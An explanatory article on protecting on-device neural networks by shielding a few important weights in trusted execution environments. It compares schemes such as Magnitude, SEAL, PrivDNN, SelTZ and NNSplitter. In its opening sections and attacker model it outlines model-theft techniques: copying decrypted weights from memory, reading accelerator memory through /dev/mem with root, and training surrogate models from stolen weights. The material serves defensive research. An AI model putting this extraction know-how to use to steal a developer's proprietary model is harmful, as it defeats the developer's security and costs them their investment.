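# Shielding only the most important weights of a neural network in secure hardware

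## What does shielding individual weights mean, and whom is it meant to stop?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers called weights, a term that RAND, the American research organisation, uses for all the learnable parameters that training produces. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers on a set of examples are good enough. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function (the most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. Most developers don't train a network from scratch, but download a public model that somebody else trained on public data and continue training it on their own data. This is called fine-tuning, and it often produces a valuable private model that still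 closely resembles the public one.

Developers increasingly ship such models to their customers' devices instead of running them on a server. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, lists the usual reasons: the user's data stays on the device, answers come faster, and the model works offline. But the customer then holds the model, and anyone who controls the device can try to copy it. A competitor who succeeds gets the model without paying for the data and computing time the developer used to train it.

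To shield individual weights, the developer keeps the true values of a small share of them in an isolated part of the processor and leaves the rest in ordinary memory. The developer chooses which to shield by giving each weight, or group of weights, an importance score. The simplest score is magnitude, the weight's absolute value. Others estimate sensitivity, meaning how much the output or the training error changes when the weight changes. The developer hopes that a copy without the most important weights will be useless to a thief. But a weight can matter a great deal to the output and still be easy to replace, for instance if a public model has nearly the same value in the same place. The defence therefore depends on whether the weights that score highest are also the ones a thief cannot replace.

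### Reading a model out of a device

Copying a model from a phone app often takes little skill. The app's package contains the model as a file with a recognisable ending, such as .tflite, which a script can extract. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier survey in which 41% of the models were stored unencrypted in the package. Encrypting the file does not prevent copying, because the app has to decrypt the model when loading it to give the processor the true values. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that then copy the decrypted model from memory.

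In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) recovered every byte of the weights of three models loaded on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar machines. The models were ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, which classify images, and DistilBERT-Tiny, a small language model. The board's main processor and AI accelerator share one set of memory chips, as they commonly do in phones, so the main processor can also reach any weights the accelerator uses. A standard driver interface gave the physical memory addresses of the weights. The attacking program then mapped those addresses into its own memory through /dev/mem, a Linux file that gives privileged programs access to the machine's physical memory, and read the weights.

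The attack exploited no bug, but it needed root (administrator rights), which is easier to get than it sounds. The owner of a development board has root from the start. Phones withhold it from their owners, but *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes mobile devices as prone to jailbreaking, which removes such restrictions. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,756 reported vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which Android uses. Naskar ran the demonstration to argue for new hardware that decrypts weights only on their way into the accelerator, but most defenders work with the hardware that devices already have.

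### What a trusted execution environment protects

That hardware is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose memory and computation the rest of the device cannot read. On phones it is usually Arm's TrustZone, which divides the machine into a normal world, where Android and the apps run, and a secure world with its own very small operating system. The hardware prevents all code in the normal world, including the operating-system kernel, from reading the secure world's memory. That code can only send a request through a fixed entry point and wait for the answer. Root access in the normal world, which was all that Naskar needed, does not give access to the secure world.

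A TEE does not hide the answers it gives out or fix faulty software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for servers, notes that the technology protects the environment and not the program running in it. Side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from such things as timing or power draw, are a known weakness of TEEs, and designers of weight-shielding schemes generally do not try to defend against them.

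Physical attacks are harder to stop because the thief has the device. Wang and colleagues point out that TrustZone does not encrypt the memory it guards, so somebody who can tap the chips can read it. Server TEEs do encrypt memory, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that still extract secrets from them. In both, the attacker fits a device between a memory module and its slot. The attacks exploit the fact that these TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says physical attacks are outside the product's scope and announces no fix. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

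That is defensible for a machine in a guarded data centre, but less so for one in a customer's hands. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves physical attacks out for a different reason, which is that they take so much time and effort that the stolen model may not be worth it. This is probably right for a photo filter, but less obvious for a language model that cost millions of dollars to train.

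### Why not shield the whole model?

Running an entire model inside a TEE could keep it secret from the device's owner, but the model often does not fit because manufacturers designed TEEs for small jobs such as guarding encryption keys. On the board that Sun and colleagues used for ShadowNet, secure applications had 14 MB of memory, while AlexNet, an old and fairly simple image classifier, takes 242 MB. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) assume about 10 MB in *NNSplitter*, a scheme that alters a few hundred weights. Microcontrollers have tens of kilobytes of secure memory, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026).

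Speed is the other obstacle. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives the often-repeated figure of a slowdown of up to 50 times, which goes back to *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018). *Slalom* compared a graphics processor (GPU) with Intel SGX, a TEE that at the time had 128 MB of protected memory and gained no noticeable speed from extra threads. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from giving up the GPU rather than from isolation itself. Phone-class hardware also slows down without its accelerator. Wu and colleagues ran the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments). The computation before the first word of the answer took 30.06 seconds on the secure world's processor and 1.94 seconds on the accelerator in the normal world, which is where existing phones leave the accelerator.

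Most of the speed gap closes once the secure world can use the accelerator. Wang and colleagues built such a system and ran whole language models inside TrustZone. On average, it took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce the first token than an optimised system outside the TEE, and generated text 1.3–4.9% more slowly after that. TEE hardware is therefore no longer too slow in general. What app developers can use on the phones people own can still fairly be called too slow, since Huang and colleagues find that mobile platforms lack any widely adopted, ready-made way to run models in a TEE. GPUs with a built-in TEE exist, but Li and colleagues put the price of one, Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, more than 15 times that of a good consumer card.

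### Whole layers or single weights

A developer who can shield only part of a model has to decide where to divide it. Several schemes divide it between layers. Zhang and colleagues tested DarkneTZ, which runs the last layer in the TEE, and Serdab, which runs the first four. This approach is simple to build because the computation crosses the TEE boundary at only one point, and the layers outside run at full speed. But a single large layer can exceed the secure memory, and an attacker can reuse every layer outside the TEE because its weights are complete and correct.

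Shielding individual weights spreads the same amount of protection over the entire network. One scheme, which Zhang and colleagues call Magnitude, shields the largest 1% of the weights, together with the ReLU steps. ResNet-18 has a little over 11 million weights, so 1% is about 110,000. At four bytes each, they take less than half a megabyte, and recording their positions takes about as much again, compared with roughly 45 MB for the full model. The computation must enter the TEE at every layer that has a shielded weight, which adds time. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works at an intermediate level, shielding whole tensors, the separate tables of weights that make up the layers.

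So fine a cut is possible because the heavy part of a layer is linear. Write $x$ for the numbers that enter the layer, $W$ for its table of weights and $y$ for the result before the non-linear step. Then

$$y = (W_{\text{exposed}} + W_{\text{shielded}})\,x = W_{\text{exposed}}\,x + W_{\text{shielded}}\,x.$$

The fast processor outside multiplies $x$ by the exposed table. The TEE multiplies $x$ by the shielded table, which takes few multiplications because nearly all its entries are zero. It then adds the two results. Apart from rounding, the sum equals what the undivided layer would have given, so the paying customer loses no accuracy. The non-linear step must come after the addition, because applying ReLU to the two parts separately and then adding them gives a different answer.

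A developer can shield a weight by withholding it or by altering it. Suppose a layer has one output and the weights 0.1, 4.0 and −0.3, and the developer shields the 4.0. If the developer withholds it, the exposed weights are 0.1, 0 and −0.3, and the TEE holds the 4.0. If the developer alters it, the exposed model has a false value in its place, say −2.0, and the TEE holds the correction, 6.0. For the inputs 1, 2 and 1, the true output is 7.8. A thief who runs the exposed weights alone gets −0.2 in the withheld version and −4.2 in the altered one. When the model runs with the TEE, the TEE adds 8.0 in the withheld version or 12.0 in the altered one, so the output is 7.8 in both.

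Withholding a weight and altering it involve the same algebra, but an altered weight can be harder for a thief to repair. If a withheld weight leaves a visible gap, the thief can try filling it with the public model's value. An altered weight looks like any other number in the table, so the thief has to find it before repairing it. It also pushes the output in a wrong direction, which is how a scheme like NNSplitter might do a lot of damage with very few weights.

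### The attacker and the two baselines

Zhang and colleagues assume a strong attacker, and *TensorShield*, by Sun and colleagues, assumes much the same one. The attacker controls the operating system and can read everything outside the TEE. Both papers also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, since a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The attacker can infer the architecture of the private model, called the victim model, from its exposed part and its outputs. The attacker can also download the public model that the developer fine-tuned to make the victim model, or an equivalent one. Like any customer, the attacker can give the victim model inputs and record its outputs.

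Some limits on the attacker favour the defender. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model returns only a label, such as "cat", without confidence scores. They checked 24 popular Android apps, and all 24 returned only labels. They also limit the attacker's queries to less than 1% of the number of training examples, which is fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures. This second limit looks more like a convention, since the owner of a device can run the model day and night and would probably run short of suitable pictures before running short of queries. Zhou and colleagues instead limit the attacker's data, because somebody with plenty of it could train a rival model and would have little reason to steal one.

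Such an attacker may want the model or its training data. Model stealing means building a surrogate model that does the victim model's task. The attacker starts from the public model, replaces its weights with any exposed weights from the victim model, and trains it on labels collected by querying the victim model. The surrogate's accuracy on the victim model's task measures the attack's success. Membership inference means deciding whether a given example, say one patient's scan, was in the victim model's training data. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker first builds a surrogate, then trains a second, smaller classifier to predict membership from the surrogate's confidence scores.

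Both results are compared with two baselines. The white-box baseline is the attack result when the developer shields nothing and the thief takes the whole model. The black-box baseline is the result when the TEE holds the whole model and the thief has only the labels it outputs and the public model. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues measured a stealing accuracy of 81.63% in the white-box case and 15.41% in the black-box case. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, the white-box figure averaged 4.28 times the black-box one. Membership inference in the black-box case was 50% accurate every time, the same as random guessing, since half the test examples were members.

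A partial shield succeeds if it reduces the attacker to the black-box baseline with much less overhead than shielding everything. TensorShield suggests allowing a margin of one percentage point above that baseline. For model stealing, the baseline is well above zero, because even a fully shielded model reveals something with every answer and the public model is a good starting point. The baseline ranged from 10.68% to 48.62% in the twelve cases, and was above 45% for all three networks on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. A surrogate's score of 46% on UTKFace can therefore mean that the shield worked as well as any shield could, while the same score on CIFAR-100 would mean that the attacker had stolen a good part of the model.

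## How are the important weights chosen and withheld?

Before shielding a small share of the weights, a developer has to rank all of them. Practical schemes use scores that take less computation than testing each weight separately. Several of these scores come from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller and faster. Testing each weight would mean setting it to zero, measuring how much worse the network does, and restoring it before testing the next. For ResNet-18, this would take more than 11 million test runs and would still miss weights that matter only in combination.

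### The scores

Ranking weights by magnitude, $|w|$, requires only the weights, and an ordinary computer can sort millions of them in seconds. The ranking does not account for the numbers the network multiplies each weight by.

In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) score groups of weights instead. Their groups come from convolutional layers, which make up most of an image classifier. Such a layer takes in a stack of picture-like grids, called channels, and puts out another stack. For every pair of an input channel and an output channel it has a kernel, a small grid of weights, often three by three. A kernel row consists of all the kernels that apply to one input channel, and its score is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values:

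$$s_r = \sum_{c,i,j} |w_{r,c,i,j}|$$

Here $r$ is the input channel, $c$ runs over the output channels, and $i$ and $j$ run over the positions in each kernel. This score needs no data either, but it can rank weights differently from plain magnitude. A row with the weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 1.2 and outranks a row with 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which scores 1.05, although the second row has the largest single weight.

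The gradient score, $|\partial L/\partial w|$, is how fast the loss $L$ (the error that training reduces) changes when the weight $w$ moves a little. Computing it requires labelled examples and a backward pass, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers. One backward pass gives the gradients of all the weights and takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. A developer who has the training data can easily do this. But training tends to stop where the gradients from different examples cancel out, so the average gradient over the training set is close to zero for nearly every weight. To get a useful score, the developer has to take the absolute value for each example or small batch before averaging.

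A gradient describes a small nudge, whereas withholding a weight removes it entirely. If the loss were a straight line, changing the weight by $\delta$ would change the loss by $\delta\,\partial L/\partial w$. Removing the weight means $\delta = -w$, which gives the first-order estimate of the damage:

$$|L(0) - L(w)| \approx \left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

This score takes the same data and computation as the gradient. But the loss does not change linearly with the weights, so the estimate is generally least reliable for large weights, which change the most when removed. In TensorShield, Sun and colleagues start from a similar score that multiplies each gradient by the weight's latest training update instead of the weight itself.

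Pruning used such scores to find weights that a network doesn't need. Zuo and colleagues cite experiments in which a network lost its smallest weights and regained its accuracy after retraining, and they infer that the small weights hardly affect security and can stay exposed. But the experiments show only that a network can work without its small weights if it keeps the large ones. They do not test whether someone who has the small weights could replace the large ones. If anything, they suggest that this is a risk, because they show how well retraining makes up for missing weights, and a thief can retrain too. The approach is still in use. *DistShield*, a scheme for on-device models, prunes repeatedly to narrow down the critical weights and protects only 0.013% of the total.

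### A neuron on which the scores disagree

Suppose a neuron, which is one output of a layer, has the weights 0.91, 0.40 and −0.06, and its typical inputs are 1, 1 and 20. The gradient below is the gradient of the neuron's output with respect to each weight, which equals that weight's input.

| Weight | Typical input | Magnitude | Gradient of the output | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
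| 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| −0.06 | 20 | 0.06 | 20 | −1.20 |

The first weight has the largest magnitude and the third has the smallest, but the third makes the largest contribution in absolute value. The true output is 0.91 + 0.40 − 1.20 = 0.11, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. If the developer withholds the first weight, the thief's copy gives −0.80, which ReLU turns into 0, an error of 0.11. If the developer withholds the third weight, the copy gives 1.31, an error of 1.20. On this input, choosing by magnitude causes less than a tenth of the error that choosing by contribution does.

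Using the loss instead of the output would not change the ranking for a single example, since all three gradients would be multiplied by the same factor. The gradient and the first-order estimate can still rank weights differently, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change in a weight, while the first-order estimate approximates the effect of removing it. If the third weight were −0.03, its gradient would still be 20, but its contribution would shrink to −0.60 and the first weight would have the largest first-order estimate.

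Most modern image classifiers rescale the values between layers, so inputs that differ by a factor of 20 are an extreme case. In practice, a weight's magnitude therefore predicts the damage from withholding it better than this neuron suggests, but it doesn't predict how easily a thief can undo that damage.

### Magnitude: the largest weights of each layer

Hou and colleagues published the scheme known as Magnitude in 2022. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 works on dividing networks between a TEE and a faster processor, and Magnitude was the only one that chose weights by their size.

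The developer sorts the weights in each layer of a finished model by absolute value and shields the largest. At the recommended 1%, the developer withholds the 1,000 largest weights from a layer of 100,000. Ranking all the weights together, instead of layer by layer, could use up most of the 1% on a few layers with large weights.

When the customer runs the model, the TEE adds the exposed and shielded parts of each layer's result, applies ReLU, and sends the output back to the graphics processor for the next layer. The complete sum therefore exists only in the TEE, and ReLU sets its negative values to zero before the output leaves.

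The attacker gets 99% of the weights, all correct, and can see where the others are missing. Hou and colleagues tested the scheme only against what Zhang and colleagues call a naive adversary, who does not start from a public model or use public data. The protection was far weaker against an attacker who does. Withholding weights can cripple the exposed model without protecting it, and this is easy to miss when the test attacker has no public model and therefore no good replacements for the missing weights.

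### SEAL: encrypting whole kernel rows

SEAL, the scheme of Zuo and colleagues, is meant to stop an attacker from stealing weights by tapping the connection between an AI accelerator chip and its memory, over which every weight travels. They assume that the chip itself is secure, and it takes the place of the TEE. Memory holds the shielded weights only in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them as they arrive.

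Encrypting everything would be safer but slow. Graphics memory usually delivers more than 160 GB per second, while a hardware encryption engine handles about 8 GB per second on average. In simulations of a graphics processor with six such engines, full encryption cut the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by 45–54% for matrix multiplication. SEAL sends less data through the engines.

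The developer computes the $\ell_1$ norm of every kernel row in a layer and encrypts the rows with the largest norms, up to a fixed share called the encryption ratio. Zuo and colleagues reason that a row of small weights tends to add little to the layer's output. As with the three-weight neuron, this is true only if the input channels have similar sizes.

Encrypting the weights alone would not keep them secret, because the values that pass between layers also go through memory. If a layer computes $Y = X\omega$ and the attacker can read both $X$ and $Y$, solving for the weights $\omega$ is ordinary algebra. SEAL therefore also encrypts the input channel that belongs to each encrypted row. Take a layer with two input channels whose first row is encrypted. One of its output channels is

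$$Y_0 = X_0\,\omega_{00} + X_1\,\omega_{10}.$$

The attacker can read $X_1$ and $\omega_{10}$. Even if $Y_0$ is also exposed, subtracting $X_1\,\omega_{10}$ from it gives only the product $X_0\,\omega_{00}$, and the attacker knows neither factor. This works because each row of weights applies to only one input channel, so an encrypted channel never multiplies an exposed weight. Shielding scattered single weights, as Magnitude does, would not separate encrypted channels from exposed weights as cleanly.

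The attacker knows the picture that goes into the network and the answer that comes out, so SEAL completely encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the final fully connected layers. It applies the encryption ratio only to the layers in between.

### How SEAL arrived at one half

Zuo and colleagues chose the ratio by experiment. They trained three image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker the remaining 5,000. The attacker made 40,000 more by altering those pictures in the directions that most affect a model's output, then labeled them using the victim model. The attacker, who also knew the architecture, built a surrogate by copying the exposed weights, filling the gaps with random numbers, and training only those.

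An unencrypted model gave a thief an accuracy of about 94%. When all the weights were encrypted, the attacker's surrogate model reached 75%. Encrypting the largest 20% of the weights lowered the attacker's accuracy to 80% on average, and encrypting 40% or more lowered it almost as much as encrypting everything.

A second test used adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who knows a model's weights can make them more easily. Zuo and colleagues made 1,000 from each surrogate and tried them on the victim model. About 20% worked when the surrogate came from a fully encrypted model. The success rate was close to 20% or lower at ratios of 50% or more, but rose rapidly at ratios below 40%. They chose a ratio of 50%, at which the simulated processor completed 93–95% as many instructions per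 cycle as an unprotected one, partly because SEAL also stores the encryption counters more efficiently.

Half the weights is far more than Magnitude's 1%, and even so these tests probably overstate the protection. The attacker had no public model to fill in the missing weights, and was also handicapped by having to keep the exposed weights fixed. In the second test, an attacker who knew up to half of the weights in the middle layers sometimes did worse than one who knew none. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the fixed, unimportant weights disturbed the training. A sensible attacker would let those weights change or discard them.

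The large number of queries also makes a partial leak harder to detect. With 40,000 labels, the attacker did so well against a fully encrypted model that only 19 percentage points separated the two baselines. Zhang and colleagues, who allowed fewer than 500 queries, measured a black-box baseline of 19.88% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The published comparison also doesn't include encrypting rows at random, so the tests can show that encrypting half of each middle layer was enough against this attacker, but not that the rows with the largest norms were the right ones to encrypt.

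### Choosing neurons by the damage they do

In *PrivDNN*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two ways an attacker could repair a partly encrypted network. Training all the weights always gave the attacker a better copy than training only the missing ones.

PrivDNN uses homomorphic encryption instead of secure hardware. This allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A hospital could run a developer's network on its own machines without learning the encrypted weights, and the developer, who holds the key, would not see the patients' scans. But encrypted arithmetic is very slow. LeNet-5, a small network, took 5,647 seconds to classify 5,000 handwritten digits with everything encrypted, and 190 seconds with five neurons encrypted. A neuron here means a filter, which is all the weights that produce one output channel.

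Ren and colleagues choose these neurons by measuring the accuracy that a paying customer would get and the accuracy that a thief would get without the encrypted neurons. They look for a set that keeps the customer's accuracy high and the thief's low. They have to consider the customer's accuracy because their design cuts the connections from encrypted neurons to unencrypted ones, so a bad choice would lower the accuracy for customers too. In a TEE scheme that adds the two parts of each layer back together, the choice doesn't affect the customer's accuracy, so its designers can choose weights purely for their effect on the thief.

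Ren and colleagues use a greedy method that tries every neuron in a layer, keeps the one that gives the best score, and repeats this until it has selected enough. The method needs labelled data and must measure accuracy again for every candidate at every step. For small networks, they could check the results against every possible choice. There are 120,120 ways to pick two neurons from the first layer of LeNet-5 and six from the second, and the best leaves the customer with an accuracy of 99.26% and the thief with 77.32%. Across 18 such settings on two handwritten-character datasets, the greedy method found the best set 13 times and came very close in the other five.

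Pruning scores were much faster to compute but worse for choosing what to hide. One pruning method, PFEC, ranks filters by their norm, much as SEAL ranks kernel rows. When Ren and colleagues used it to pick one neuron from each of the first two layers, the customer's accuracy was 98.50% and the thief's was 98.46%. That pair ranked 48th out of 96 possible pairs, about what a random pick would achieve. Hiding only two neurons may never lower the thief's accuracy much, and the ranking also penalises accuracy lost by the customer. Still, all four pruning methods they tried tended to leave the thief's accuracy too high.

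Measuring how much accuracy a network loses when weights are withheld does not show how hard that loss is to repair. Encrypting half the neurons in the first two convolutional layers of VGG-16 cut the accuracy of a thief's copy on CIFAR-10 from 90.22% to 55.90%, but retraining on 1,000 labelled pictures brought it back to 83.60%. A network trained from scratch on 1,000 pictures reached only 49.94%, so the exposed weights added more than 33 percentage points to the thief's accuracy.

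With both layers completely encrypted, the repaired copy scored 30.18%, which is lower than the attacker could have scored by training a network from scratch. The gap is larger for GTSRB, a collection of photographs of traffic signs, where the repaired copy scored 5.42% and the network trained from scratch scored 91.45%. As in SEAL's second test, a score below what the attacker could get without the exposed weights is a sign of a poor attack. The protection is no stronger than the higher score indicates, because the attacker could train from scratch instead.

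### Choosing weights against membership inference

The schemes described so far try to stop a thief from copying the model. *SelTZ* (2024) instead tries to prevent membership inference. Its scheme runs in TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer. The attacker records the intermediate results that appear in the normal world while the model runs, and gives them to a classifier trained to recognise members of the training set.

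SelTZ gives priority to whatever is needed to keep activation outputs (the results of ReLU) and the final output in the secure world. If memory remains, it adds other layers in order of the score $1 - d/D$, where $d$ is the layer's distance from the output and $D$ is the depth of the network, so layers near the output come first. Within each chosen layer, it shields a fixed share of the weights. The developer can select individual weights with the largest magnitudes, or the rows, columns or small square blocks with the largest sums of absolute values.

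The experiments compare these choices with random selection and with the Shapley value, a weight's average effect when it joins every possible combination of the other weights. Computing this value exactly is infeasible for a real network, so the experiments use estimates from samples. On CIFAR-100, the attack was right 91.0% of the time against an unprotected AlexNet, 94.2% against VGG-7 and 94.8% against ResNet-20, where guessing would give 50%. Selection by magnitude brought the attack's accuracy close to 50% and was the most consistent method across the three networks. The Shapley value worked well for AlexNet but failed for the other two, where 100 samples were too few for a useful estimate. On a second dataset, ImageNet-Tiny, selecting blocks and other patterns worked better than selecting single large weights when the protected share was small.

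For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, however, choosing weights by importance score made little difference, since shielding a random 10% of them also brought the attack down to about 50%. The paper suggests that the network's structure spreads sensitive information more evenly over the weights. A simpler explanation may be that leaving out almost any tenth of the weights garbles the intermediate results this attack depends on.

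Defeating this attack is therefore weak evidence that a score would stop model stealing. SelTZ's attacker accepts the garbled results, but a thief who wants the model can replace the missing weights with those of a public model and train the copy until it works.

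## How can altering a few hundred weights disable a copied model?

A false weight can do far more harm to a stolen copy than a missing one, because the developer can choose a harmful value. Zhou and colleagues used this idea in NNSplitter. They altered 275 of the 11.17 million weights in a ResNet-18, which cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.07% to 10.00%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The method works on a trained model, so the developer needs labelled data but does not have to retrain it.

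### Which weights NNSplitter can alter

NNSplitter starts by ruling out nearly all the weights. The developer picks two numbers, $c$ and $\epsilon$, and a mask $M$ marks each weight $w_i$ as available (1) or not (0):

$$M(w_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |w_i - c| \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developer computes $c$ by taking the median weight of each layer and averaging the medians. The weights in a layer usually cluster around zero, so $c$ is close to zero. For the ResNet-18, $c$ was −0.0012 and $\epsilon$ was 0.00008, which left only the weights between −0.00128 and −0.00112.

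The band is so narrow because the TEE later undoes the changes as if every altered weight had originally been exactly $c$, rather than storing each one's true value. This makes each restored weight wrong by at most $\epsilon$. Zhou and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ small enough that the model would keep its accuracy even if every weight in the band became $c$. The closer $c$ is to the median of all the weights, the more weights fall in the band, and the smaller $\epsilon$ has to be.

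Altering weights in a band near the middle of each layer's weights also lets the changes spread over the whole network. Zhou and colleagues found such changes harder to undo by fine-tuning than changes in a single layer.

### How it finds the false values

Write $\Delta W'$ for the list of changes, which is zero wherever the mask is zero. The developer looks for the changes that solve

$$\min_{\Delta W'} \; -L\big(f(x;\, W + \Delta W'),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert \Delta W' \rVert_0$$

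$$\text{subject to} \quad 0.95 \min_j w_j \;\le\; w_i + \Delta w'_i \;\le\; 0.95 \max_j w_j \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ and $y$ are training examples and their labels, and $L$ is the loss. The minus sign makes the optimisation raise the loss, so it searches for the changes that make the answers as wrong as possible. The $\ell_0$ norm, $\lVert \Delta W' \rVert_0$, is the number of weights that change, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one.

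The constraint keeps every false value between 95% of the model's lowest original weight and 95% of its highest. If the true weights run from −0.8 to 1.0, the false ones must lie between −0.76 and 0.95. Without a limit, the optimisation could keep raising the loss by making a few weights enormous, and a thief would spot them at once. Zhou and colleagues take the range from the whole model, though, so a false value can still be large for its layer.

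### How it picks the filters

The model has millions of weights, and the penalty alone still left too many of them changed. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow changes in only a few filters, where a filter is all the weights that produce one output channel. Trying every combination of filters to find the best one is impractical. A standard VGG-11 has eight convolutional layers with 64 to 512 filters each, so picking just one filter from each layer gives about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ combinations.

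They train a second network, called the controller, to choose. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying something, getting a score and making high-scoring choices more likely. Each trial has three steps:

1. The controller goes through the layers and picks one or more filters in each, according to probabilities that it has learned so far.
2. The developer applies the mask to those filters and optimises the false values.
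3. The developer measures the altered model's accuracy on held-out examples. The reward $R$ is minus that accuracy.

After $m$ trials, the developer updates the controller's own weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L_c(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t; \theta)\,(R_j - b),$$

where $\pi(a_t; \theta)$ is the probability the controller gave to its choice $a_t$ and $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose recent trials left the model with an accuracy of 50% on average, so that $b = -0.5$, and a new choice of filters brings it down to 30%. Then $R - b$ is $+0.2$, and the update makes those filters more likely next time. The search ends when the accuracy stops falling.

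One filter from every layer of the ResNet-18 adds up to about 31,500 weights. If the controller picked that many, the narrow band and the penalty on changes together eliminated 99% of them, leaving 275.

### What the TEE has to store

When a customer runs the model, the fast processor computes each layer with the false values in place. The result is wrong only in the output channels of the chosen filters. For each altered weight with correct value $c$, false value $v$ and input $x$, the TEE adds $(c - v)\,x$ to the corresponding channel.

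If a weight of −0.00115 in the ResNet-18 is given a false value of 0.95, the thief's result for an input of 1 is off by 0.95115. For the customer, the TEE restores the weight to −0.0012, so the result is off by 0.00005, an error about 19,000 times smaller. In seven of the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the customer's accuracy did not change, and in the other two it fell by 0.01 percentage points.

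The secret takes up only 829 bytes in the TEE. Recording one position among 11.17 million weights takes 24 bits, since 23 bits can number only 8.4 million. The 275 positions take 825 bytes, and $c$ takes another four. Magnitude, which shields 1% of the same network, needs roughly a thousand times as much.

Storing a single $c$ instead of 275 separate values saves about 1,100 bytes, which matters little when Zhou and colleagues assume 10 MB of secure memory. It also weakens the protection, because every altered weight was close to zero before the change. A thief who finds one can set it to zero and almost exactly restore its original value.

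### Small weights that do large damage

The weights that NNSplitter alters are originally among the smallest in the network, though surveys sometimes describe it as a scheme that shields large weights. Li and colleagues, for example, list it beside Magnitude under "Shielding Large-Magnitude Weights". Going by the published settings, no altered weight in any of the nine models originally had an absolute value above 0.0073, and a scheme that shielded the largest 1% would normally have left such weights exposed. The label fits only the false values, since Zhou and colleagues describe the change as going "from small to large". *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024), another survey, groups NNSplitter better by discussing it with AdvParams, which also alters very few weights.

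The first-order estimate, which multiplies the gradient by the size of the change, explains why altering small weights can be enough. Withholding a small weight changes it very little, but altering it can change it by nearly the size of the model's largest weight, whatever its original value. The weight's original size therefore hardly matters compared with how strongly the network responds to a change in it.

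In the neuron with weights 0.91, 0.40 and −0.06 and typical inputs 1, 1 and 20, withholding the −0.06 caused an error of 1.20. If these three weights were the whole model, the developer could raise the −0.06 to about 0.86 under NNSplitter's limit, causing an error of 18.5. Lowering the 0.91 as far as the limit allows would change the output by less than 1.

Convolutional layers make the damage worse because they apply the same weight at every position in the image. In an early layer, one altered weight can change about a thousand of the layer's outputs for a 32-by-32-pixel image. Every filter in the next layer normally takes the affected channel as an input, so the error spreads to later layers.

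This also means the altered weights are not important to the true model in any ordinary sense. The restored model sets all of them to $c$ and loses no accuracy. A thief who copies the exposed model has nearly everything that makes the true model accurate, and lacks only the list of which weights the developer altered.

### The results, with and without the controller

Zhou and colleagues applied NNSplitter to nine pre-trained models. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The random-weights column gives the accuracy after altering the same number of weights at random positions, with false values optimised in the same way. The last column shows how many more weights had to be altered to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing when the filters in each layer were chosen at random instead of by the controller.

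| Dataset | Model | Weights altered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random weights | Extra weights with random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG-11 | 313 | 93.73% | 10.00% | 92.90% | +53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 231 | 93.71% | 10.00% | 92.03% | +82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MobileNetV2 | 340 | 93.97% | 10.00% | 86.41% | +26% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 876 | 92.39% | 10.78% | 91.42% | +41% |
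| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 275 | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% | +81% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 835 | 93.91% | 10.48% | 78.18% | +36% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 782 | 70.50% | 1.34% | 64.34% | +51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 96 | 68.28% | 1.31% | 56.35% | +125% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 447 | 74.29% | 1.00% | 50.92% | +90% |

The altered ResNet-18 has an accuracy of exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10, probably because it gives the same answer to every picture. The test set has 1,000 pictures in each of its ten classes, so any network that does this is right exactly 10% of the time.

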